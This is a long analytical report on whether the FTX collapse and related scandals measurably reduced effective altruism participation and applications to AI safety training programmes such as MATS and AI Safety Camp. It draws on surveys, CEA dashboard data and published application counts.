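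In the follow-up survey, 46 per cent wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, and 26 per cent did not. Forty-one per cent agreed that EA had a "vacuum of leadership", and 22 per cent disagreed. A Rethink Priorities researcher put little weight on the leadership result because the wording was somewhat leading and unhappy people might agree with any complaint offered.

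The reasons people gave in their own words are more informative. Of the 398 respondents, 304 explained what made them less satisfied, and 13 per cent of those, about 40 people, named FTX as a very important reason. Another 4 per cent named the OpenAI board's attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and 3 per cent named harassment scandals. Only 1 per cent, about three people, named Nonlinear, although Pace's accusations against it were just three months old. More people (16 per cent) objected to the movement's focus on AI, existential risk and longtermism, a complaint about priorities that would exist without any scandal.

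### What members stopped doing

The follow-up also asked members whether they had stopped doing various things for the movement.

| Reported change | Share | People, out of 398 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas | 31% | about 123 |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% | about 60 |
| Stopped using online EA spaces | 6.8% | about 27 |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA ideas or projects | 6.3% | about 25 |
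| Stopped attending EA events | 5.5% | about 22 |
| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4.3% | about 17 |
| Stopped donating | 2.5% | about 10 |

The most common change damaged EA's reputation but may not have harmed AI safety projects. A member who tells a student about an AI safety fellowship without mentioning that EA donors pay for it is still recruiting for the fellowship. Temporary silence was also fairly common among satisfied members, which suggests that some of them were waiting for the bad press to pass. Most of the other changes were common among people who rated their satisfaction below the midpoint of the scale and rare among those above it. The many one-point drops in 2022 therefore probably had little practical effect, since a member who went from 8 to 7 was still well above the midpoint.

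Seventeen people stopped working on EA projects and ten stopped donating, which is too few to support strong conclusions. The percentages also have no baseline from before FTX, and every year people leave jobs and stop giving for reasons such as children, rent or boredom. Over the previous year, 39 per cent of respondents had become less engaged with EA and 29 per cent more engaged, but the question did not cover their reasons.

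Selective dropout may also have made these shares much too low. If 10 in every 100 members had left by the end of 2023 and all of them had stopped working on EA projects, adding 4.3 per cent of the remaining 90 would bring the total to about 14 per cent, more than three times the measured share. This total would overstate the loss to AI safety if some of the ten had left the movement but kept their jobs in AI research.

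Records of participation and giving are better evidence than what people say they expect to do. In the 2022 survey, 84 per cent of members thought they would probably still be involved in EA in three years' time, and in 2024 the figure was 86 per cent. Yet Rethink Priorities could find fewer than a quarter of the trackable 2022 respondents in its data two years later. Survey fatigue probably explains most of the gap, but neither figure reliably measures how many people stayed. The 38 per cent who said they were less likely to associate with EA answered within two months of the collapse, at the height of the bad press. Many of them could have acted on that view without any project losing an applicant or a donation.

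### Members who prioritise AI risk

None of these surveys reported separately on people who work at AI safety projects. The closest group is members who think EA should give high priority to AI risk, but Rethink Priorities' December 2022 analysis grouped them with members who favoured work on pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to humanity's future. The more strongly respondents supported these longtermist causes, the fewer concerns they had about EA's organisations, leaders, community and principles. Stronger supporters were also less likely to distance themselves from EA in public, and they trusted Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours more. Respondents who favoured work on global poverty and mental health tended to report more concern on every question.

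Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between groups in how far satisfaction had fallen. Longtermists, the members most likely to apply to AI safety projects or work for them, reported being the least put off, which may be good news for those projects. But they were happier with the community to begin with, and people who like an organisation tend to give kinder answers about it, so they may have lost as much goodwill as everyone else.

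Longtermists were also more likely to report that the crisis had harmed their mental health in the short term. More of them may have lost a Future Fund grant or had friends who did, so their distress may reflect lost money as much as damaged reputation.

By 2024, Rethink Priorities was reporting AI risk separately. Members who gave it a higher priority were more satisfied with the community, and this link was among the strongest for any cause, but their expectation of staying in EA hardly varied with that priority. Global health and poverty was the dominant cause in the early surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, but by 2024 AI risk shared the top place with it and was rated higher than in 2022.

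That increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that FTX turned members against AI safety as a cause. But without the scandal, ChatGPT might have raised the rating further. Dropout could also have raised it, if members who cared most about global poverty left in greater numbers. Those members had more concerns about FTX, and in the 2022 survey they were less likely to expect to stay in the movement.

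Invitees to the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who help to run EA, mostly agreed in a survey that AI safety outreach should usually leave out EA ideas, and that top universities should have separate student groups for EA and AI safety. They also mostly agreed that AI safety needed many more people who were not into EA. The answers don't show whether they favoured this separation because they worried about reputational spillover or because they thought AI safety had outgrown EA.

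## Participation in effective altruism programmes before and after FTX

By 2023, CEA was publishing sign-up and attendance figures for its programmes on a public dashboard. In October of that year, 11 months after the bankruptcy, an anonymous EA Forum user compiled them in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023). The user argued that CEA had taken too much comfort from surveys, and that most measures of activity had worsened when FTX collapsed. This is still the fullest case that a scandal measurably harmed EA. The figures cover EA's general programmes, so they are relevant to AI safety projects only to the extent that those projects recruited through the programmes.

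### The anonymous analysis

The author drew mainly on CEA's dashboard, as it stood in mid-September 2023, and on a similar one for EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund. The author charted each series, marked November 2022 and looked for a change in the trend. Where the raw data were easy to get, the author also compared each month with the same month a year earlier, which removes seasonal swings such as the start of the university year. Nobody fitted a statistical model to distinguish a change in trend from ordinary noise. A Rethink Priorities researcher suggested one in the comments, and the author agreed but lacked the time and skills to do it.

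| Series | Before the collapse | By late summer 2023 | Apparent turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter subscribers | Gaining 289 a month | Losing 153 a month, as first published | November 2022 |
| Views of the introductory web page | Fairly steady for years | Lowest since 2017 | November 2022, or February 2022 |
| Forum users who log in each month | Up 143% on the year in October 2022 | Level with August 2022 | November 2022 |
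| Hours spent on the forum | Growing fast | Level with April 2022 | November 2022 |
| Forum posts with at least two upvotes | Growing | Level with April 2022 | August 2022 |
| Participants in CEA's online courses | More than in 2021 | Mostly fewer than in 2022 | Early 2023 |

The author also found falls in the number of donors to EA Funds and in new giving pledges.

Web traffic was harder to interpret than the table suggests. The homepage of EA's main website drew 10,000 to 20,000 views a month for five years. Views reached about 50,000 in October 2022, after MacAskill published his book *What We Owe the Future*, and about 90,000 in November. Many of the November visitors presumably wanted to read about a fraud, so the analysis used views of the introductory page as a better sign of real interest. Those views fell to a record low, but the decline may have started in February 2022 and been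 temporarily interrupted by the book. An error in CEA's tracking also made the data for March to May 2022 unreliable.

By March 2023, Google searches for EA had returned to their early 2022 level. But in the summer of 2023, eight of the 19 most common related searches were clearly negative, including "effective altruism cult", compared with one in early 2022.

The author drew no conclusion from conference attendance. Attendance at EA Global rose in London and fell in the San Francisco Bay Area, where CEA had changed both the venue and the month. EA Global is selective, so applications would have been a better measure of interest. The author's only evidence on applications was a second-hand remark by Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that they seemed unaffected. Attendance at EAGx, a series of smaller regional conferences, fell in Berlin, where the organisers had a reduced budget,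 and hardly changed in Australia (284 people in 2022 and 290 in 2023).

### How many newsletter subscribers went missing

The newsletter gives the cleanest monthly series. From June 2020 to the start of November 2022, it gained an average of 289 subscribers a month and shrank in only one month, by four people. From the start of December 2022 to the start of September 2023, it lost an average of 153 a month. If the earlier trend had continued for those nine months, the list would have gained 2,601 subscribers (9 × 289). Instead it lost 1,377 (9 × 153), a shortfall of 3,978.

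Angelina Li, who prepared the dashboard's data at CEA, then found a bug. The list had 58,742 subscribers in September 2023, not the 58,136 shown on the dashboard. She called the difference minor and said the total had been flat since the middle of the year, whereas the author had described a steady decline. The correction adds 606 people, only 1 per cent of the list, but it reduces the loss by 44 per cent, to 771, or about 86 a month. The shortfall becomes roughly 3,400. More than three quarters of that is growth that did not happen, and the rest is a net loss of subscribers.

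The expected growth of 289 subscribers a month is also questionable. Li's annual totals (54,285 for 2021 and 59,538 for 2022) imply a gain of about 440 a month in 2022, the year the book came out. For growth since June 2020 to average 289 a month, it must have been only about 165 a month before 2022.

| Growth expected without FTX | September 2023 total | Shortfall after nine months |
|---|---|---|
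| 289 a month | As first published | 3,978 |
| 289 a month | Corrected | 3,372 |
| 165 a month | Corrected | 2,256 |

By these estimates, the newsletter had 4 to 6 per cent fewer subscribers than it would otherwise have had. Many subscribers never open it, and in 2024 only about one in five clicked on any link. If the missing subscribers would have been as active as the rest, the newsletter lost roughly 500 to 800 active readers, spread across all the causes that EA supports.

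### Replies and rejoinders

A member of 80,000 Hours' outreach team replied with figures from the charity, one of the largest sources of new EA members. Website visits, podcast listening, new newsletter subscribers and applications for careers advice all dipped in the first half of 2023 but had recovered by the third quarter. She thought FTX was plausibly an important cause of the dip, but the charity had also spent very little on marketing in the last quarter of 2022. The author accepted that these figures looked much better than the rest and added a note to the post.

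If association with Bankman-Fried were enough to drive people away for years, 80,000 Hours should have been among the first to lose its audience, because few EA organisations were closer to him. It had helped steer him towards earning to give, and its homepage still featured him when FTX collapsed. But it also had, as far as the staff member knew, the biggest outreach team of any EA organisation, and advertising can replace readers who leave. Its recovery therefore shows that an organisation closely linked to him could still find an audience within a year, with some spending on marketing, but not how many of its earlier readers stayed.

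The same staff member argued that 2022 was a poor baseline because its second half was a period of exceptional growth, after which some decline would be expected anyway. Several of the author's series had only returned to their levels of 2021 or early 2022, which she described as a return to normal growth. AnonymousEAForumAccount disagreed strongly, arguing that returning to an earlier level is not normal growth if the series had been rising for years, and that unsustainably fast growth usually slows gradually, whereas forum growth stopped abruptly.

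The argument holds for a long trend, but less well for a burst of publicity. The people a book tour brings in stop arriving soon after it ends. Newsletter growth in 2022 was more than double its earlier pace, so a sharp slowdown that winter was likely even without FTX's collapse, but a loss of subscribers was not.

Other commenters pointed to inflation and falling cryptocurrency prices. The author replied that neither fits the timing. Bitcoin had lost about two thirds of its value before FTX collapsed, and US inflation had been high since spring 2021. A crypto crash also wouldn't make people spend less time on a forum. The author considered the breadth and timing of the downturn "extremely strong evidence" that FTX was the main cause.

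The charts contain perhaps three separate pieces of evidence about participation (the website, the forum and the courses), rather than the six or more they appear to, because several of the measures overlap. The newsletter found many of its subscribers through the introductory pages of EA's website, so when fewer people visited those pages, fewer signed up. The 80,000 Hours staff member pointed out that the two declines were therefore not independent signs of falling interest. The forum measures overlap too, since someone who stops logging in also stops adding to the hours spent there.

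West, who was running CEA at the time, raised the most damaging objection by pointing out that many EA organisations, including CEA, had paused or reduced their outreach after FTX. The newsletter could therefore have stopped growing for lack of promotion, even if its reputation was undamaged. The author conceded this but thought it a poor explanation for the forum, because regular users return without advertising.

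One commenter argued that the comparison with past trends was too favourable to EA. Anyone who had known in September 2022 that public interest in powerful AI would surge in 2023 would have predicted faster growth for a movement that had warned about it for years. He compared EA to a company whose shares stay flat while its sector rises by 35 per cent. This makes the harm from FTX larger than any of the charts imply, but how much larger depends on how many people worried about AI would otherwise have gone to EA's newsletter and courses, which nobody knows.

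### Li's estimates for 14 projects

In August 2023, Li collected annual data from 14 EA and related projects for the Meta Coordination Forum, and projected figures for the rest of the year, often crudely. She grouped the measures by how much commitment each activity takes. Reading a newsletter counts as early-stage, using the forum or taking a course mostly as middle-stage, and attending a conference or applying for a grant as late-stage. Early-stage growth slowed from about 73 per cent in 2022 to 30 per cent in 2023, and late-stage growth from 61 to 8 per cent. Middle-stage growth rose from 53 to 68 per cent.

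Each figure is an average of measures that Li weighted by programme size and by her judgement of how much they revealed about EA. She found that other weights gave similar results. She thought the choice of measures mattered more, and her tables support this. The 80,000 Hours newsletter makes up 35 per cent of the early-stage weight, and she projected that it would grow by 74 per cent in 2023. Without the newsletter, early-stage growth falls from 78 per cent in 2022 to about 5 per cent in 2023.

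Three organisations let Li use their data in the averages but not publish the data itself. Anyone can recompute the averages without those measures.

| Stage | 2022, as published | 2023, as published | 2022, public measures only | 2023, public measures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 73% | 30% | 73% | 30% |
| Middle | 53% | 68% | 65% | 45% |
| Late | 61% | 8% | 67% | −6% |

Including one withheld measure changes the late-stage result from decline to growth, and including three changes the middle-stage result from a slowdown to an acceleration. The withheld programmes may well have been thriving, and Li had no reason to exclude them. But outsiders cannot check the numbers behind the claim that EA's later stages kept growing in 2023. The public measures include attendance at EA Global and EAGx, which Li projected would fall by 21 and 22 per cent respectively.

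The annual totals also do not show when growth stopped. If use of a website climbs evenly from 100 to 200 during one year and stays at 200 throughout the next, the yearly average rises by a third, from 150 to 200, even though use did not grow during the second year. That probably explains why Li projected a 48 per cent rise in the forum's monthly users for 2023 while AnonymousEAForumAccount, who had the same dashboard, saw a plateau. The monthly series is a better guide to the effect of an event in November.

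Five of the ten measures in Li's early-stage table carry EA's name, and all five fell in 2023: Wikipedia views by 27 per cent, Google searches by 21, participants in CEA's introductory course by 18, homepage views by 3 and newsletter subscribers by 1. The other five, which all rose, were the newsletter and website of 80,000 Hours, the visits and subscriptions of Astral Codex Ten (a blog that many rationalists read) and the newsletter of a careers charity for animal advocates. Neither Li nor the anonymous author compared these two groups. Li's few measures specific to AI safety also mostly rose.

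This pattern would appear if the scandal had damaged the EA label more than the projects around it, but two other causes would also produce it. First, news about FTX had inflated searches, Wikipedia views and homepage views in 2022, so they were bound to fall. West and Li both accepted that this exaggerated the slowdown. Second, the remaining declines were in the newsletter and the introductory course, which both belong to CEA, and CEA had cut its outreach while 80,000 Hours resumed its advertising. Even after its fall, the course was on track for 1,155 participants in 2023, more than the 1,026 it had in 2021.

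### Decline until 2024, growth in 2025

Engagement with most of CEA's programmes fell moderately in both 2023 and 2024, and CEA made little effort to prevent this. In July 2023 it described the rate at which new people were finding EA as already healthy or better. *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, says that CEA "explicitly deprioritized" growing the community during 2024 and announces its first concerted effort at growth since FTX.

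*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that the number of people engaging with CEA's programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025 at every level of commitment, against targets of 7.5 to 10 per cent. The number of people exploring EA, the lowest level, rose from about 47,000 to 58,000. The number actively involved rose from 8,000 to 10,000, and the number "committing to impact" rose from 3,900 to 4,900. CEA counts most of this last group by their attendance at EA Global.

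Some of the growth rates in the detailed table do not match the counts beside them.

| Measure (unique people) | 2024 | 2025 | Growth as printed | Growth from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors who viewed three or more pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | 30% | 30% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked on a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | 18% | 18% |
| Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 | 1% | 1% |
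| Attendees at EA Summits | 409 | 1,095 | 168% | 168% |
| Attendees at EAGx and similar events | 2,866 | 3,238 | 20% | 13% |
| Graduates of online courses | 561 | 769 | 37% | 37% |
| Graduates of introductory fellowships, pilot universities | 113 | 235 | 209% | 108% |
| Attendees at EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | 28% | 28% |
| Highly engaged members, groups with standard support | ~200 | ~275 | 135% | about 38% |
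| Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 | 233% | 133% |

In three rows, CEA seems to have given the 2025 count as a percentage of the 2024 count instead of the percentage increase. For example, a rise from 36 to 84 is an increase of 133 per cent, not 233 per cent. These rows involve few people, and the headline growth figure still holds, since the rounded totals for the three levels give growth of 23 to 26 per cent.

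The growth came largely from CEA doing more. It held nine EA Summits in 2025, up from three in 2024, while average attendance per summit fell from about 136 to 122. It also moved its East Coast conference to New York, sent more emails to potential attendees and redesigned its website. Its total spending rose by only 0.4 per cent on a like-for-like basis, so a bigger overall budget does not explain the growth, but spending aimed at newcomers rose by 24 to 59 per cent, depending on how one counts marketing.

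EA Netherlands, a national group, also grew in 2025. It reported that completions of its introductory course rose from 36 to 87 and attendance at its EAGx conference from 380 to 517. In a comment on the report by Li and colleagues, James Herbert, who helps to run the group, put the cost of delivering and advertising the course at about €149 per completion. If spending another €149 produces another graduate, the number of graduates depends heavily on the budget, and a low number in 2023 may reflect only a lack of spending.

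CEA's counts by level of commitment start in 2024, so whether participation is back at its 2022 level depends on how large the "moderate" declines were. If participation fell by 10 per cent in each of two years, a 25 per cent rise would return it to about its 2022 level (0.9 × 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.01). If it fell by 15 per cent in each year, the same rise would leave it about 10 per cent below that level.

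The newsletter had about 59,500 subscribers at the start of December 2022. *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), by the forum's former head, whose team also ran the newsletter, reports that it passed 60,000 for the first time in mid-2025 and reached nearly 64,000 by the end of January 2026. So it took about two and a half years to return to its December 2022 level. Had it kept growing by 289 subscribers a month, it would have reached about 70,500 by the end of January 2026. At a slower pace of 165 a month, it would have reached about 65,800. Measured against this more cautious baseline, most of the gap had closed.

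For 2026, CEA set growth goals of 10 to 15 per cent, below its 2025 growth, so that it could prepare for faster expansion from 2027. The team behind the forum and newsletter stopped focusing on growth that year, except for a board that lists jobs and other opportunities. Poor results for the forum and newsletter in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of that year's scandals.

CEA's highest level of commitment is closest to what an AI safety project needs. It covers people who used CEA's programmes at some point in the previous three years and now hold a job that CEA considers high-impact, according to their LinkedIn profiles. Their number rose by 20 per cent, from about 2,250 in 2024 to 2,700 in 2025, and CEA's best guess is that it grew about as fast in 2024. The count covers all causes, and CEA does not claim to have caused the job changes. The count also lags, because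 someone who found EA in 2022 may take a job in 2025, so people whom FTX kept away in 2023 might only now be missing from the applicants. Still, the supply of EA-trained staff was apparently growing in 2024, even though participation fell that year.

### Reputation, money and caution

FTX's collapse cut funding for outreach and events in the same weeks that it damaged EA's reputation, and it made charities' boards cautious. As part of its legal response, the board of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of CEA and Giving What We Can, told Giving What We Can to pause its giving-season campaigns. Organisers of the 2023 conferences had smaller budgets and offered attendees less help with travel. These changes would have lowered participation even if nobody had thought worse of EA, and they began too close together for a monthly chart to separate their effects.

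The anonymous author proposed checking whether the newsletter shrank because more people were unsubscribing or because fewer were joining. More people unsubscribing would make disillusionment the likely reason, while fewer joining would make reduced outreach more plausible. The dashboard gave only the net change, which is consistent with either. Suppose, hypothetically, that 500 people joined and 211 left each month before the collapse, for a net gain of 289. The later net loss of 86 could mean that 125 joined and 211 left, which would suggest reduced outreach. It could equally mean that 500 joined and 586 left, which would suggest disillusionment.

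Some direct evidence of reputational harm exists, but it is based on recollection and relates to CEA itself. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), Zach and Oscar, CEA's head and chief of staff, wrote that damage to EA's name, "real and imagined", made some potential recruits to CEA's communications team nervous. One candidate told a colleague that she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her CV. The team had planned to grow from one full-time member to seven in 2025 but ended the year with three. Zach and Oscar also gave other reasons for the shortfall, including fierce competition for a small pool of suitable people.

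Forum use should depend on money less than the other series do, because the forum is free to read and its core users already know where it is. The former head recalled that as engagement declined, even technical improvements that had seemed sure to help made little difference. In 2025 CEA cut the forum's staff from about five full-time posts to two, and the number of logged-in users held steady. This supports the anonymous author's view that forum use reflects members' interest more than CEA's efforts to attract them.

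By that measure, interest fell for about two years, but from a peak that the scandal had created. The former head called this peak the "FTX bump" and regretted that drama attracts more engagement than anything else. The accusations against Nonlinear produced another, smaller spike in September 2023. Some users may also have moved to LessWrong, the rationalists' forum and a main venue for writing on AI safety, which Li projected would have 51 per cent more monthly logged-in users in 2023 than in 2022. Readers who left the EA Forum for LessWrong would no longer appear in CEA's dashboard, but AI safety projects could still recruit them.

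## Applications to AI safety programmes

Anyone the scandals had put off AI safety could choose not to apply to a training programme. Several programmes have published application counts, which test the claim of harm more directly than polls or newsletter figures do. The longest series comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for two to three months, mostly in Berkeley. MATS had roughly 100 applicants in the summer before FTX collapsed and more than 2,000 in the summer of 2026.

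### MATS before and after FTX

The MATS fellowship, then called SERI MATS, closed applications for its winter 2022–23 intake on 24 October 2022, 18 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The next deadline, 7 May 2023, was therefore the first at which FTX's collapse could have reduced applications. It was also the first since ChatGPT's release. MATS's retrospective on its summer 2023 programme reports 461 applicants, and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports 429 for the following winter. The later counts below come mostly from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The numbers of fellows in summer 2022 and summer 2025 come from MATS, including its page on the summer 2025 cohort.

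| Intake | Applicants | What the figure counts | Share accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 94 | Inferred: 31 ÷ 33% | 33% | 31 |
| Winter 2022–23 | – | Applications closed before FTX collapsed | – | – |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | Reported applicants | 15% | 60 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | Reported applicants | 15% | 63 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | Completed applications | – | – |
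| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | Completed applications | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | Completed applications | about 7% | 98 |
| Summer 2025 | about 2,280 | Inferred, first stage only: 98 ÷ 4.3% | 4.3% | 98 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | Completed applications | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | First-stage applications, without duplicates | 5.7% | about 120 |

The inferred figures are rough because some people turn down a place. If MATS had offered 35 places in summer 2022 to fill 31, it would have had about 106 applicants, not 94. Either way, the summer 2023 total was more than four times as large. Some of that growth was probably normal for a new programme, since MATS first took open applications in summer 2022, when it had only seven mentors. The winter 2022–23 count would be a better baseline, but MATS's comparison of cohorts starts in 2024.

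MATS also changed what it counts, so the apparent 52 per cent growth in its comparison, from 1,454 applications for summer 2025 to 2,210 for summer 2026, is misleading. The 2025 figure covers people who finished every stage. The 2026 figure, minus seven duplicates, is the number who submitted the first form, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and 212 of them failed the initial screening. The closest 2025 equivalent is the inferred 2,280. On that basis, applications did not grow between the two summers and may have dropped by about 3 per cent.

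An earlier change to the application process may have exaggerated the jump to 1,184 in summer 2024. To apply for winter 2022–23, people had to answer mentors' questions, some quite hard. By summer 2024, applicants first filled in a quick form and received the mentors' questions weeks later, as one recalls in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. If the 1,184 includes people who completed only the form, some of the growth reflects an easier application.

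The number of MATS applicants fell only once close to the scandals, from 461 to 429 (7 per cent) in the second half of 2023. Those applicants had heard about FTX, and many will have heard the accusations made against Nonlinear that September. But MATS has had fewer applicants in winter than in the preceding summer every time it has published both figures. The number fell by 26 per cent in 2024–25 and 11 per cent in 2025–26, so the 2023 fall was the smallest of the three.

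People also had other reasons to apply elsewhere that winter. MATS had cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, and Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running two programmes of its own. One scholar told MATS that they would otherwise have joined Constellation's Astra Fellowship. Rocket and colleagues had heard of one person put off by the lower stipend. They mention nobody who stayed away because of a scandal, though such a person would have had less reason to write in.

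The number of fellows is a poor measure of demand because money and mentors' time determine the number of places. In both 2023 intakes, MATS lacked the funds to admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted. Lowering the stipend that winter allowed it to take about 18 more people. At the old rate, it would have had about 45 scholars, a quarter fewer than in the summer, even if demand had been the same.

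Mentors can withdraw their support too, and they are working AI researchers, a group the polls missed. MATS had seven mentors in summer 2022, 15 in summer 2023, 57 in summer 2025 and about 100 in summer 2026. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, about twice as many as it took. Ten of the 15 mentors in summer 2023 had also mentored in the winter programme that began in the week of FTX's collapse. We don't know how many of the winter mentors chose not to return, and MATS mentors are already committed to AI safety. Still, MATS would have struggled to grow this way if researchers had been ashamed to be seen with it.

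### Other programmes

Other programmes have published less, and some of their figures measure places on offer instead of applications.

| Programme | What it counted | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Team applications | 229 (2022), 219 (2023), 222 (2024) |
| ARENA | Applications | about 330 (round 5), 280 (round 6), 370 (round 7) |
| SPAR | Projects on offer | 46 (spring 2025), over 80 (autumn 2025), over 130 (spring 2026) |
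| BlueDot Impact | Applications, then graduates | 450 applications (2022 alignment course); over 2,000 graduates of all its AI safety courses by early 2024 |

AI Safety Camp, which forms small teams around research projects, has the only one of these series that uses a consistent definition before and after FTX's collapse. If its timetable was similar to later years, when applications opened in November, it probably received most of its applications for 2023 during the winter of 2022–23, after the collapse but before much of the growth in public interest in AI risk. The number of applications fell by 10, or 4 per cent.

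A count this small also varies by chance. If people decide independently whether to apply, the total would often change by 20 from one year to the next even if the programme's appeal stayed the same. Allowing for that, the camp's figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 22 per cent to a rise of 14 per cent. The camp is therefore unlikely to have lost a third of its applicants that winter, but it could have lost a fifth.

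Application numbers can change substantially without a scandal, as they did at ARENA, which trains people in the engineering skills that safety research needs. Applications fell by about 15 per cent between its fifth and sixth rounds, then rose by about 32 per cent for the seventh, which ARENA called its most competitive so far. These rounds took place more than two years after FTX's collapse, when there were few EA scandals. If the same fall had happened in early 2023, many people would have blamed FTX.

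SPAR pairs part-time participants with mentors for three months. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025, and its calls listed over 80 for that autumn and over 130 for spring 2026. This growth reflects mentors' willingness to take part, since each project needs someone to run it. The project counts don't measure how many people applied, and they don't cover 2023.

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI safety. The number of applications to its February 2023 alignment course would be especially informative, but BlueDot has not given that number. BlueDot did no marketing at the start of that year and relied entirely on word of mouth, so if members of EA had stopped recommending courses, this one would have suffered more than an advertised one. Over 2,000 people had graduated from BlueDot's courses by early 2024, which suggests fast growth, but BlueDot also went from launching a course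 every four or five months to being able to launch one every month, so it had many more places to fill.

University AI safety groups were also growing, according to MATS, which cited their "recent growth" in spring 2023 as a reason for advertising to them but gave no numbers. If students were leaving EA groups for AI safety groups on the same campus, the training programmes might not have noticed any loss.

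### How a loss could be hidden

While ChatGPT was drawing new people to AI safety, MATS was also recruiting more actively. For summer 2023 it advertised on Twitter and through the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Before the deadline, MATS reported that it had not yet seen a massive influx from these sources. That suggests most of the growth in applications came from elsewhere, although many people apply in the last few days.

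Suppose the scandals had put off a fifth of the people who would otherwise have applied to MATS for summer 2023. The 461 who did apply would then be the remaining four fifths:

461 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 576

Losing about 115 applicants because of the scandals would count as measurable harm if anyone could establish it. But MATS would still have received 461 applications, more than four times as many as the summer before, compared with about six times as many without the scandals. Nobody could have said in advance which increase ChatGPT, more mentors and better advertising would normally produce.

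A forecaster could have detected the loss only by predicting applications to within about 20 per cent, which is difficult for a programme whose intake had recently more than quadrupled. ARENA's numbers changed by 15 and 32 per cent between rounds even when the programme was much more settled.

Losing 115 potential applicants would not have left any places empty. MATS accepted 69 applicants and was short of money and mentor time, so it would also have accepted about 69 out of 576. If the 115, a fifth of that larger pool, were as good on average as those who applied, they would have taken about 14 of the 69 places. The scandals would therefore have replaced about 14 scholars with people who would otherwise have narrowly missed out.

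How much that matters depends on how good the next-best applicants were. Rocket and colleagues described the people MATS narrowly rejected as generally quite talented, and in winter 2023–24 MATS turned down some applicants with perfect scores in a coding test. But in summer 2023 one mentor took nobody because no applicant met their standards, so one more strong applicant could have led to a project that did not otherwise happen.

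MATS also believes that a few exceptional scholars account for most of its impact, so a programme can lose a lot of value without its numbers falling much. In the example, the scandals would have put off about two of the ten best potential applicants, with a one-in-five chance of losing the very best. The loss would be greater if strong candidates were easier to put off than weak ones, which is plausible because they have more job offers.

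Application counts also overstate the number of people interested in the field. In summer 2026, 567 of about 2,200 MATS applicants (26 per cent) had applied to an earlier intake, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Many people also apply to several programmes at once. If 300 people each apply to one programme in one year and three the next, total applications rise from 300 to 900, though no new people have applied. Even if scandals put off 60 of the 300 in the second year, the total would still rise to 720.

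The number of first-time applicants is more useful for detecting harm, since repeat applicants have already overcome any doubts about the field's reputation. MATS had 1,633 first-time applicants in summer 2026. The same figure for each year since 2022 would show whether new people kept applying, but MATS has published it only for that summer.

### Flat numbers in a growing field

One commenter argued that EA should have grown faster in 2023, given the surge of interest in AI, and the same argument applies to individual projects. By that standard, AI Safety Camp must have suffered, since its applications stayed at about 220 while public interest in AI risk multiplied.

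Li's estimates give a rough measure of that interest. She projected that Google searches for existential risk from AI would rise by 269 per cent in 2023, after rising by 42 per cent in 2022, while searches for EA fell by 21 per cent after rising by 186 per cent. She also projected a 213 per cent rise in views of Wikipedia's pages on AI safety and AI risk.

Comparing 2023 with 2021 avoids the spike in EA searches that FTX caused in 2022. By Li's figures, searches for EA in 2023 were about 2.3 times their 2021 level (2.86 × 0.79), while searches for AI risk were about 5.2 times their 2021 level (1.42 × 3.69). Public interest in AI risk grew from 2022 to 2023 even as interest in EA fell. This is good news for AI safety projects, but people who search for a term after reading a headline rarely go on to apply for a research fellowship.

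Li also had figures for activities that take more effort. The number of well-received posts about AI on LessWrong was on course to grow by 102 per cent in 2023, after growing by 143 per cent in 2022. Growth in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund slowed from 111 to 27 per cent. If growth had stayed at 111 per cent, the fund would have received about two thirds more applications in 2023 than Li projected (2.11 ÷ 1.27 = 1.66).

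If every AI safety project should have grown as fast as searches for AI risk did, AI safety programmes should have received 3.69 times as many applications in 2023 as in 2022.

| Project | Change in applications, 2022 to 2023 | Difference from the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer intakes | +390% (2022 inferred) | 33% more |
| Long-Term Future Fund | +27% | 66% fewer |
| AI Safety Camp | −4% | 74% fewer |

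This would mean that the scandals drove away three quarters of AI Safety Camp's applicants and none of MATS's. But MATS also had ties to EA. Its scholars typically sought grants from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy to continue their research, and until 2023 its name referred to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university project closely tied to the movement. If association with EA had kept three quarters of applicants away from the camp, MATS should have lost many too.

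The camp had more ordinary problems, including shortages of money and staff. Its organisers listed competition from new programmes as a reason it had fewer applicants than it might have had. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reported that one camp had a record 159 participants but only two staff, the fewest ever. A newcomer in 2023 could choose between the camp and a growing number of alternatives, some of which paid a stipend and provided housing, so the camp's share of applicants could have fallen sharply even if its reputation had not suffered.

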